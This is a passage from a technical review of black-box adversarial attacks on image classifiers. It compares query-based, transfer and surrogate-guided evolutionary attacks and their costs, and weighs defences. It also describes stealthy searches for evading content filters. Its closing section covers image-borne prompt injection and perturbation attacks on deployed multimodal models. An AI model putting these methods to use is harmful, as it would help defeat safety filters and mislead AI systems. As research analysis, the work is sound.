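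The claim that DPAttack needs fewer queries than a search by repeated halving has a different weakness, because its low theoretical query count does not show that the attack can correct a single pixel on its own. Halving takes about 17 steps to isolate one value among 150,528. DPAttack's theoretical query count for a region of equal gradient signs is the number of runs in the starting pattern that overlap the region. Liu and colleagues find that the largest gradient values often form regions of a single pixel, which by definition overlap exactly one run, so the theoretical count is one. But DPAttack flips the whole run, including neighbours that may already have had the right sign. The measured success rates are better evidence for the method than this theorem.

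### An independent benchmark

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks under the same rules. Of these, 16 used the classifier's scores and 13 used only its labels. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 images, one per class, and limited perturbations to an L∞ norm of 0.03 or an L2 norm of 3. They allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. When they repeated tests on five random selections of images, the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

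Among attacks that use scores, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter was the best method that estimates gradients. Attacks that also use a surrogate model did better overall. But at a bound of 1/255, Square Attack matched the best of them, with a success rate of 31%.

Zheng and colleagues benchmark 11 score-based attacks that work without a surrogate. None of them uses CMA-ES, so the results do not show how Square Attack compares with CMA-ES. The benchmark also includes label-only attacks, one of which is an "Evolutionary attack", presumably the (1+1)-CMA-ES of Dong and colleagues. RayS did better than this attack and the other label-only random searches. The benchmark does not include DACES, which appeared later.

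### Why figures from different papers rarely match

Changing a single condition can alter an attack's results more than changing the algorithm does. The examples below come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, except the one about the query budget, which comes from Liu and colleagues.

| What changed | Attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016) | Square Attack on ResNet-50 | Mean queries rose from 73 to 652 |
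| Network, from VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | Square Attack, ε = 0.05 | Mean queries rose from 31 to 197 |
| Budget, from 1,000 to 5,000 | TtBA on ResNet-50 | Success rose from 32.5% to 67.5% |
| Images attacked | Bandits on VGG-16 | Failures fell from 8.4% to 2.0% |
| Images included in the mean | Square Attack on Inception-v3, L2 bound of 5 | Mean queries fell from 1,100 to 352 |

The bandits example comes from a software error. The network had been trained on rescaled pixel values, but the original code did not rescale them when it selected images that the network classified correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the selection and found far fewer failures than the original paper had reported.

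In the last row, the ranking of Square Attack and SimBA depends on which images are counted. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries over all the images it fooled, and SimBA averaged 651 over all the images it fooled. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many harder images. On the images that Square Attack, SimBA and bandits all fooled, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

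Input size matters too, because the same L2 bound allows a smaller change per value in a larger image. Targets also differ between studies. Zheng and colleagues chose the class in the middle of the classifier's ranking, while Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a class at random.

A test of Square Attack and CMA-ES with the same loss and the same images would take little compute. At the published query counts, attacking 1,000 images on Inception-v3 with both methods would take about a million classifier evaluations.

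## Transfer attacks and their combination with evolutionary search

A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and submits it to the target, so it needs only one query per image. Many of these examples fail, but even a failed one can be a good starting point for an evolution strategy.

### How a transfer attack works

1. Download or train a surrogate that recognises the same classes as the target.
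2. Use the surrogate's gradient to compute an adversarial example. I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, repeats x ← clip(x + α sign ∇L(x)), where L is the surrogate's loss and α is the step size.
3. Submit the result to the target.

A transfer attack works if the surrogate and target networks have similar gradients. Suppose the target's loss is nearly linear within the perturbation bound and every component of its gradient has the same magnitude. If the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign for 55% of the input values, the perturbation achieves 55 − 45 = 10% of the largest possible change in the target's loss. Random signs on 150,528 values typically achieve about 0.26%.

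Networks trained on similar photographs learn to rely on many of the same patterns, but each also relies on some of its own. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Transfer Attack* that ordinary attacks exploit fine, texture-like detail that affects one architecture but not another.

Targeted adversarial examples transfer less often because both networks must assign the same wrong label. If the surrogate classifies an altered image of a bus as "ostrich" and the target network classifies it as "crane", the image succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted attack aiming for "ostrich".

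### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Anyone can download a surrogate for ImageNet. If the target has unusual classes, the attacker has to collect images and train one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and colleagues, has the target label the training data:

1. Collect a small set of images and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
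3. Make a copy of each image, shifted a fixed distance in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and query the target for the copy's label.
4. Add the copies to the training set and return to step 2.

The surrogate need not be very accurate, as long as its decision boundaries lie close to the target's.

The training set doubles in every round, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used 150 starting images and six rounds in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, or 9,600 queries by this formula. Copying only κ randomly chosen images per round after round σ reduces the total to n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, this example would take 2,400 queries.

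9,600 queries is nearly the usual query budget for attacking a single image, but the attacker makes them only once. Over 1,000 attacked images, they average fewer than ten per image. A surrogate for ImageNet would probably need many more queries.

### How often examples transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under the same rules. Most of the tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 images. The L∞ bound was 16/255, or about 0.063, compared with 0.05 in many tests of query attacks. The table gives untargeted success rates.

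| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
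| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, but its perturbations transfer less often than those from a single gradient step because its later steps exploit features specific to the surrogate. MEF looks for a perturbation for which nearby perturbations also give a high loss, so that it still works if the target's loss differs slightly. OPS applies image transformations and random perturbations while computing the gradient. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

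The last column overstates the attacks' effect. The success rate in these tests counts every image that the target mislabels, including any it mislabelled before the attack. Even the weakest attacks score about 40% on the adversarially trained network, so ordinary mistakes probably account for most of that figure. *Season* (2026), another transfer study, uses only images that the surrogate labels correctly, but this does not exclude images that the target already mislabels.

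Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, with 300 steps instead of ten. The three attacks below transform the image before computing the gradient, and each fooled the surrogate on every image in the targeted test.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
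| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |

L2T averages 56.6% over all networks and defences and Everywhere Attack averages 41.3%, yet the paper's text describes Everywhere Attack as the best of the targeted attacks that transform the input. Nearly all the targeted attacks succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained network. OPS is listed at 45.2% against that network, more than twice its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, which suggests an error.

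How well an attack transfers also depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that every attack tested transferred much less well from Inception-v3 to a vision transformer than the other way round. Some attacks work with only one kind of surrogate. For example, *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) notes that ATT, an attack designed for transformers, cannot use a convolutional surrogate.

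Several surrogates usually work better than one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacking four convolutional networks together raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%. But ensembles can still transfer poorly. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), a simple ensemble attack based on I-FGSM had an average success rate of 20.3% on nine transformers and 27.6% on eight convolutional networks.

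### Latent Transfer Attack

Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) is designed to avoid the fine detail that transfers badly. It encodes the photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, then changes the latent vector z to raise the surrogate's loss on the decoded image. The decoder tends to turn small changes in z into smooth changes in the image.

The attack takes 150 gradient steps. Each step averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions of the image, and every tenth step smooths the change to z. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them.

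Shaar and colleagues used 1,000 images to compare LTA with earlier attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the strongest earlier attacks were P2FA and BFA, which disrupt the surrogate's middle-layer features.

| Target | LTA | P2FA | BFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 96.3% | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| VGG-16 | 92.8% | 98.2% | 93.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.4% | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.9% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
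| ViT-B/16 | 71.3% | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| PiT-B | 91.1% | 65.5% | 72.1% |
| Visformer-S | 92.1% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| Swin-T | 91.4% | 82.5% | 83.4% |

P2FA beats LTA on all four convolutional targets, while LTA leads on all four transformer-based ones. Over these eight targets, LTA's average success rate is 88.7%, compared with 81.3% for P2FA. The paper reports a higher average for LTA, 89.9%, because it includes the surrogate, which LTA fooled every time.

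LTA's perturbations are larger than its stated bound of 16/255 allows. The paper reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 0.077 per pixel value. An image within the bound would have a ratio of at least 24.05 decibels. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack changes it by about 0.050. LTA's lead on transformers may therefore come partly from larger changes, and the comparison would be fairer if every attack had the same measured distortion.

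People can also see changes of this size. In a small study, eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They rated 91.5% of clean photographs as original, compared with 57.0% of images from DiffAttack (a diffusion-based attack that transfers less well), 19.0% from LTA and 11.5% from P2FA.

### Starting an evolutionary search from a surrogate

An evolution strategy normally starts from the original image, with no preferred search direction. A surrogate model can provide a better starting point, better directions, or both.

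On a 224 by 224 colour image, a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient is about as accurate as a paired NES estimate from 3,000 queries (1,500 pairs). The surrogate saves the attacker those queries, but only while its gradient still points in a useful direction.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) compares several ways to use a surrogate. Trans-NES runs PGD on the surrogate and starts NES from the result. P-RGF mixes the surrogate's gradient into the random directions that it tests on the target. Trans-P-RGF does both. The paper's own attack, TREMBA, uses surrogates to build a new search space.

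All the attacks targeted the class "tench", a kind of fish, on ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 0.03125 and up to 50,000 queries. The surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The table gives mean queries, adjusted for differences in success rate. If an attack failed more often than the most successful one, each extra failure counts as 50,000 queries. The parsimonious attack's figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper and presumably follow the same rule.

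| Attack | What the surrogates provide | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Nothing | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| Parsimonious | Nothing | 9,767 | 8,024 | 6,970 | 8,575 |
| Trans-NES | Starting point | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| P-RGF | Directions | 6,951 | 10,221 | 11,563 | 14,596 |
| Trans-P-RGF | Both | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
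| TREMBA | Starting point and search space | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

Starting points and directions taken from surrogate models help most on VGG-19, which is closely related to one of the surrogates. On MobileNetV2, the better starting point reduces NES's queries by only 9%, and P-RGF needs more queries than NES. The parsimonious attack, which uses no surrogate, beats Trans-NES on three of the four networks.

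### TREMBA's learned search space

TREMBA trains a generator with two parts. An encoder E compresses the photograph x into a latent vector z = E(x), which has 1,568 numbers for a 224 by 224 image. A decoder D turns z into a perturbation,

δ = ε tanh(D(z)),

which always stays within the bound. Training adjusts both parts until their perturbations fool the surrogates by a large margin.

To attack a new image, TREMBA first tries the perturbation decoded from z = E(x). If this fails, it runs NES on z, with 20 samples per update. The decoder mostly produces patterns that fool the surrogates, so the search uses few queries on patterns that wouldn't fool any network. The perturbations for "tench" resemble fish scales.

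The small number of variables does not explain why TREMBA needs fewer queries. AutoZOOM also searches the latent space of an autoencoder, but it trains the autoencoder only to reproduce images, without using a classifier. It succeeded on 26% to 32% of images in the targeted test, compared with 96% to 99% for TREMBA. Shrinking AutoZOOM's latent space lowered its success rate in untargeted attacks.

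In easier attacks, TREMBA often succeeds before any search. It needed an average of 8 queries for untargeted attacks on VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 with ε = 0.05. Since one search update takes 20 queries, its first query must have fooled these networks on well over half of the images.

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service with ten images and a limit of 500 queries. TREMBA changed the top label on nine images with an average of 8 queries, while NES changed it on seven with an average of 245. A changed top label is weak evidence of a successful attack when several labels fit a picture, and Huang and Zhang doubted whether the labels after one Trans-NES attack were wrong.

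### CMA-ES on a learned distribution

*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines surrogate models with CMA-ES. Its CG-Attack trains a normalizing flow to turn Gaussian noise into perturbations suited to a given image. The flow learns from random perturbations and the surrogates' scores for them.

CG-Attack keeps the flow's mapping fixed and uses CMA-ES to adapt its input Gaussian based on the target model's outputs. The surrogates thus provide the shape of the search distribution, which full CMA-ES can hardly estimate in thousands of dimensions with a normal number of queries. The search can still adjust the distribution for each image.

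Feng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. When they attacked one network, they used the other three as surrogates, except with SignHunter, the score-based sign search, which uses no surrogate. The means exclude failed attacks.

| Target | CG-Attack: success | Mean | Median | SignHunter: success | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
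| ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 210 | 21 | 100% | 278 | 48 |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 139 | 21 | 100% | 285 | 124 |
| VGG-16 | 99.4% | 77 | 1 | 100% | 219 | 64 |
| SqueezeNet | 99.3% | 133 | 21 | 100% | 316 | 72 |

If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, CG-Attack's mean query count on ResNet-18 rises to about 475, and SignHunter does better there. CG-Attack keeps its lead on the other three networks.

CG-Attack also beat TREMBA in most of these tests, but TREMBA did far worse here than in its own paper. It needed a median of 81 to 131 queries, whereas Huang and Zhang had reported means of 8 to 27 at the same bound on similar networks. The test images and surrogates differed, but the gap is large enough to make the comparison between CG-Attack and TREMBA unreliable.

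### When the surrogate is a poor match

An attack that uses a poor surrogate can perform worse than one that uses none. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) argues that transferring a whole generator carries over a "surrogate bias", caused by differences in architecture and training data, and recommends transferring only part of the generator, as CG-Attack does. *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that the quality of TREMBA's latent space depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target.

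Feng and colleagues tested a clear mismatch by attacking an adversarially trained ImageNet network with normally trained surrogates:

| Attack | Surrogate | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | None | 60.1% | 1,585 |
| P-RGF | Adversarially trained | 21.2% | 7,791 |
| TREMBA | Adversarially trained | 51.3% | 3,952 |
| CG-Attack | Normally trained | 63.3% | 1,374 |
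| CG-Attack | Adversarially trained | 72.1% | 1,305 |

With the mismatched surrogates, CG-Attack leads SignHunter by only 3.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the lead is 0.4 points. CG-Attack seems to lose most of its advantage when the surrogates are unsuitable, but it does not do worse than SignHunter. P-RGF and TREMBA do worse than SignHunter even with adversarially trained surrogates.

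A surrogate may not provide useful gradients even if its architecture is similar to the target's. Huang and Zhang attacked a digit classifier using a surrogate with the same architecture but different weights. P-RGF, which uses the surrogate's gradients, succeeded on 68.5% of images, while NES succeeded on 97.9% without a surrogate. On another convolutional network, the rates were 39.9% and 90.3%. Huang and Zhang note that a gradient describes the surrogate only near one image and can be misleading.

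### Two attackers compared

Suppose two attackers want ResNet-34 to label photographs as "tench", with ε = 0.03125 and up to 50,000 queries per image. One uses TREMBA with the four surrogates, while the other has no surrogate and uses the parsimonious attack. The figures come from Huang and Zhang, except those in the third and last rows, which follow from the other rows.

| | With surrogates | Without |
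|---|---|---|
| Training images | 49,000 | None |
| Passes through the training images | 500 | None |
| Training examples processed | 24.5 million | None |
| Success rate | 96.38% | 94.86% |
| Mean queries (adjusted) | 1,206 | 8,024 |
| Mean queries, every failure counted as 50,000 | About 2,970 | About 9,540 |

The surrogates reduce the mean number of queries by a factor of 6.7, or 3.2 if every failed attack uses its full budget. Failures account for about 1,810 of TREMBA's 2,970 queries, so an attacker using TREMBA could save many more by giving up earlier. The surrogates save about 6,600 queries per photograph, or 6.6 million for 1,000 photographs. The saving may not justify the training if the attacker has only one photograph. A new target class requires a new generator.

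TREMBA averaged 183 queries in untargeted attacks on the same network, compared with 499 for the parsimonious attack, and both always succeeded. At ε = 0.05, TREMBA may need only a few dozen fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. TREMBA averaged 27 queries on ResNet-34 and 8 on VGG-19, while Square Attack averaged 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16 in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

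## What queries cost in practice and how defenders respond

Commercial image-recognition services charge so little per picture that money rarely limits an attack on a single image. Waiting time, account restrictions and defences that degrade the classifier's answers can matter more.

### Price and waiting time

According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, label detection in July 2026 cost $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month and less after that. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* (September 2025 version) lists the first 1,000 images each month as free and later ones at $1.50 per thousand. By default, Google Cloud accepts at most 1,800 images a minute for label detection. The last column of the table assumes that each answer takes half a second and that the attacker waits for it before sending the next image.

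| Queries | AWS | Google Cloud | Time at 1,800 a minute | Time one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.50 | Free | 17 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | $10.00 | $13.50 | 6 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 30,000 | $30.00 | $43.50 | 17 minutes | 4.2 hours |

The 2018 attack on Google's service, which took an estimated 20,000 queries, would cost $28.50 at these prices. AWS sets default limits of 5 to 100 calls per second for most image operations, depending on the operation and region. At 5 calls per second, 10,000 queries take 33 minutes.

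Research is more expensive because it needs many images. Attacking 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each would cost $7,200 on AWS, even with volume discounts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that earlier label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the cost.

CMA-ES can submit a whole generation at once, while a (1+1)-ES has to wait for each answer. This shortens the attack but does not lower its price. With 25 candidates per generation, 10,000 queries take 400 rounds, or 200 seconds at half a second per round. Google's rate limit extends this to about six minutes. Google accepts up to 16 images in one request, so each generation takes two requests.

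This advantage matters most to an attacker with one image. An attacker with 25 images can run 25 (1+1) searches in parallel and send just as many queries at once. Other attacks can also use batches, such as HopSkipJump, which can submit all the queries for one estimate of the boundary's direction together.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Many attackers would target a filter that blocks forbidden content, such as nudity on a social network. The filter flags a query if it puts the image in a forbidden class. An ordinary upload costs the attacker almost nothing, while a flagged one can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

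cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for example, allowed 1,000 photographs in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. The estimate is an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about how their filters work.

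Most label-only attacks repeatedly measure the distance to the decision boundary by binary search. With 1,000 possible positions, this takes about 10 queries, and the filter flags about half of them. A search that starts on the misclassified side and moves towards the original in small steps may take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. A coarse search followed by a fine one takes at most about 63 queries, and the filter flags two. Debenedetti and colleagues built "stealthy" versions of existing attacks from such searches.

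The paper tested the attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs and treated the original class as forbidden. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 norm of 10. The figures for the stealthy versions are derived from the ratios in the paper. The last two columns give the total cost in units of one ordinary query.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries | Cost if c_flagged = 1,000 | Cost if c_flagged = 10,000 |
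|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 | 0.95 million | 9.5 million |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 1,345 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 712 | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |
| OPT | 4,975 | 4,756 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| Stealthy OPT | 686 | 1.7 million | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | 611 | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

The four original attacks rank in the same order by flagged queries as by total queries, but the gap between the Boundary Attack and OPT is narrower because the filter flags 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries and only 51% of OPT's. The order changes once the attacks use stealthy searches. With a stealthy search, OPT, the least efficient of the four, triggers fewer flags than the original HopSkipJump.

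By these figures, the stealthy HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 ordinary ones, a ratio within the estimated range. The stealthy version would also cost about $1,100 per image at AWS prices. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that L2 attacks of this kind may not be worth their cost against real security systems.

The result is clearer for RayS, the label-only search over sign patterns. The original attack needed 328 queries to reach a median L∞ norm of 8/255, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. One stealthy version needed only about 215, with 138 flagged. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries for the same norm, with 1,789 flagged.

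*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any ratio between the two costs. It adapts the boundary search and the gradient estimate to minimise total cost, and reports better results than the stealthy attacks.

The table includes no evolution strategies, but the definition also applies to score-based ones. If success means leaving the forbidden classes, an untargeted attack that starts from a forbidden image and stops at its first success has every query flagged except the last. A CMA-ES attack that takes 259 queries would thus trigger 258 flags. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would return confidence scores at all.

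DACES samples candidates on both sides of the boundary, so the filter would not flag all its queries. In 37.8% of its generations, at least five of the six closest candidates had the correct label. At that rate, the filter would flag at least 4,900 queries in an attack of 30,000, while Debenedetti and colleagues allowed their attacks only 1,000 flagged queries per image.

They also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. The original attack needed 225 queries to reach a median norm of 32/255 (0.125), and 172 of them were flagged. The stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. (Elsewhere the paper reports a 21% increase in total queries, but these figures give 38%.) A platform that acted after every seventh violation would have stepped in 24 times against the original attack and 11 times against the stealthy one. At AWS prices, either attack would cost less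 than 50 cents, so the account restrictions would be a much greater obstacle than the fee.

The changes were visible, and four times as large as those in the ImageNet comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the detector was harder to fool because it accepts only ordinary image files, whose 256 brightness levels cannot represent very small changes. If EvolBA started from such a file and drew candidates with σ = 0.001, about 95% of the pixel values would round back to what they were. Rounding would barely alter tiled changes of 0.05, since they span about 13 levels.

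### Rounded and missing scores

A service can round or withhold its scores without changing any label, so this defence does not reduce accuracy. Users do lose some information about how confident the classifier is.

Rounding the reported scores hurts an evolution strategy by creating ties. Suppose the true-class probabilities of 25 candidates average 0.970, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the service reports two decimals, all 25 scores are 0.97 in about 73% of generations, and CMA-ES cannot rank the candidates. With three decimals, only about one pair in seven is tied, so most of the ranking is preserved.

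Rounding the scores best protects images that the classifier labels with great confidence. If the true class has probability 0.9999 and a single rival has the rest, the logit lead is 9.2. The lead must fall to 5.3 before a score rounded to two decimals drops below 1.00. Once the search gets past this plateau of constant scores, the same change in the logits moves the probability much more, so rounding gives less protection.

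Rounding scores hampers NES more than CMA-ES if NES samples very close to the current image. The two pictures in a pair then usually receive the same score, so the pair contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. CMA-ES can sample more widely, which makes the scores differ more. But a very coarse scale would stop both methods. The commercial nudity detector, for example, returned only a whole number from 1 to 5.

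A defender who withholds all scores forces the attacker to rely on labels. At AWS prices, the median targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues would cost $11.55 with all scores and $2,360 with labels alone. The label-only attack takes 2.7 million queries, which would require 25 hours at 1,800 queries a minute. Newer attacks such as DPAttack have made this defence much weaker in the untargeted case.

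### Random noise

A service can also add random noise to its scores. If two candidates differ by Δ and each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the service puts them in the wrong order with probability

Φ(−Δ / (τ√2)),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With τ = 0.01, this is 44% for a difference of 0.002, 24% for 0.01 and only 0.02% for 0.05.

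The (1+1)-ES often overrates its current candidate if it stores that candidate's score and never measures it again. Among 100 equally good candidates, the best reading is typically 2.5τ better than its true score, so the algorithm rejects later candidates that are real improvements. CMA-ES ranks each generation afresh and averages several candidates, which limits the effect of a single lucky reading.

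On a nearly linear score, the useful part of each CMA-ES step shrinks by the factor

s / √(s² + τ²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores. If the noise is as large as this spread, the step keeps 71% of its useful part. If the noise is three times as large, it keeps 32%, and at ten times it keeps 10%. The attack still moves in the right direction on average, but needs more queries.

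Defenders can also add noise to the image before classifying it. This affects label-only attacks too, because an image close to the boundary no longer has a fixed label. Suppose the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every pixel value. For a pair of NES samples with σ = 0.001, the noise in the score difference is then about 14 times as large as the signal. A random tiled pattern of ±0.05 with 7 by 7 tiles changes the score by 2.5 to 17 times as much as the noise does, depending on how similar the gradient is within each tile. These figures assume a nearly linear score, but they suggest that fine pixel noise would hinder NES much more than the wide, tiled sampling in most CMA-ES attacks.

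How much added noise reduces accuracy depends on where it is added. Noise added only to the reported scores need not affect the label, but noise added to the image makes classification harder for ordinary users' images too, and more of it gives more protection but causes more mistakes. Noise in the image also makes a single success unreliable. An adversarial image exactly on the decision boundary would get the original label about half the time when resubmitted. Evaluators should therefore submit each successful image several times to test this defence fairly.

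### Near-duplicate queries

Ordinary users mostly send unrelated pictures, while an attacker sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A defender can store a compact record of recent queries and raise an alarm when too many resemble each other. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two such systems, one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) and Blacklight (2022), but did not test their stealthy attacks against either.

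An evolution strategy inherently generates candidates that are close together. In a 224 by 224 colour image, two random patterns of ±0.05 around the same photograph are about 27 apart in L2 distance. If the pixel values of two unrelated photographs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the photographs would be about 137 apart. A pair of NES samples with σ = 0.001 is less than 1 apart. Candidates also move closer together as the search distribution narrows, so a long attack becomes easier to detect as it continues.

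Duplicate detection leaves the classifier and its accuracy unchanged. It raises false alarms because some honest users upload bursts of nearly identical photographs or frames from a video. Attackers have also adapted to it and made it less effective, so its success against unmodified attacks overstates the protection it gives.

### Adversarial training

Rounding, noise and monitoring interfere with the search, whereas adversarial training makes the classifier require a larger perturbation before its label changes. CMA-ES still gets informative scores against an adversarially trained classifier and can rank the candidates, but there may be no adversarial example within the bound.

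A larger query budget helps little against adversarially trained networks. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Meunier and colleagues, CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images within 20,000 queries, and its successful attacks took 1,676 queries on average. Given that average, at most 17% of the successes can have taken more than 10,000 queries, so the last 10,000 queries added no more than about seven percentage points to the success rate. Adversarial training also cut 𝒩ATTACK's success rate on CIFAR-10 by more than 60 percentage points, and DACES needed larger perturbations on the robust ImageNet networks.

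Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests under I-FGSM, their adversarially trained network mislabelled 39.7% of images and a normal Inception-v3 mislabelled 17.7%. These figures are only a rough guide to mistakes on ordinary images, because both include some images that the attack fooled. The protection from adversarial training is also specific to the kind of change used in training, and did not extend to EvoSeed's generated images.

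### Deployed multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also classify images. In their 2026 survey of evolutionary computation, Dong and colleagues argue that gradient-free search suits deployed models that return only labels, scores or generated text. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an evolutionary attack on a deployed multimodal model used as an image classifier. The closest work differs in its goal, search method or target model.

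*Chameleon* (2025) runs a genetic algorithm against a multimodal system through its programming interface. It aims at prompt injection by hiding instructions in a picture that take effect when the system shrinks it. The genetic algorithm succeeded in 91% of trials with an average of 15.8 calls. Hill climbing, which improves one candidate at a time, succeeded in 87% with an average of 12.5 calls. With 100 trials, a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

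*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to look for wrinkle-like distortions that mislead vision-language models. The algorithm searches a small set of wrinkle parameters but gets its scores from a surrogate classifier, so the attack doesn't show how many queries an evolutionary search would need against a deployed model.

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, do query the model they attack. Their method, HardPatch, works as follows:

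1. Divide the picture into patches, black out each one in turn, and measure how much the model's answer changes. A separate text encoder compares the two answers.
2. Replace the most sensitive patch with random noise.
3. Try several small random changes to this noise, and average those that move the answer further from the original.
4. Move the noise in that direction and repeat. If the answer has not changed enough after a fixed number of steps, add the next patch.

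Ai and colleagues call the third step gradient estimation, but it is close to the mean update of an evolution strategy that weights all successful candidates equally. Their attack also shows that a text answer can reveal more than a class label. "A brown dog on grass" and "an animal in a field" differ measurably, so an evolution strategy could rank candidates that would tie if the model returned only a label. But if the model words its answers differently each time, the comparison becomes noisy.

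Transfer attacks have been tried on better-known models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of altered pictures submitted to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows successes and failures on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People judged 32% of its pictures to be altered when the changes were limited to 16/255. In one example, GPT-o3 zoomed in on a region it described as "glitchy" but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. These examples show that small changes can mislead deployed multimodal models, but they don't include query counts for an evolutionary search.
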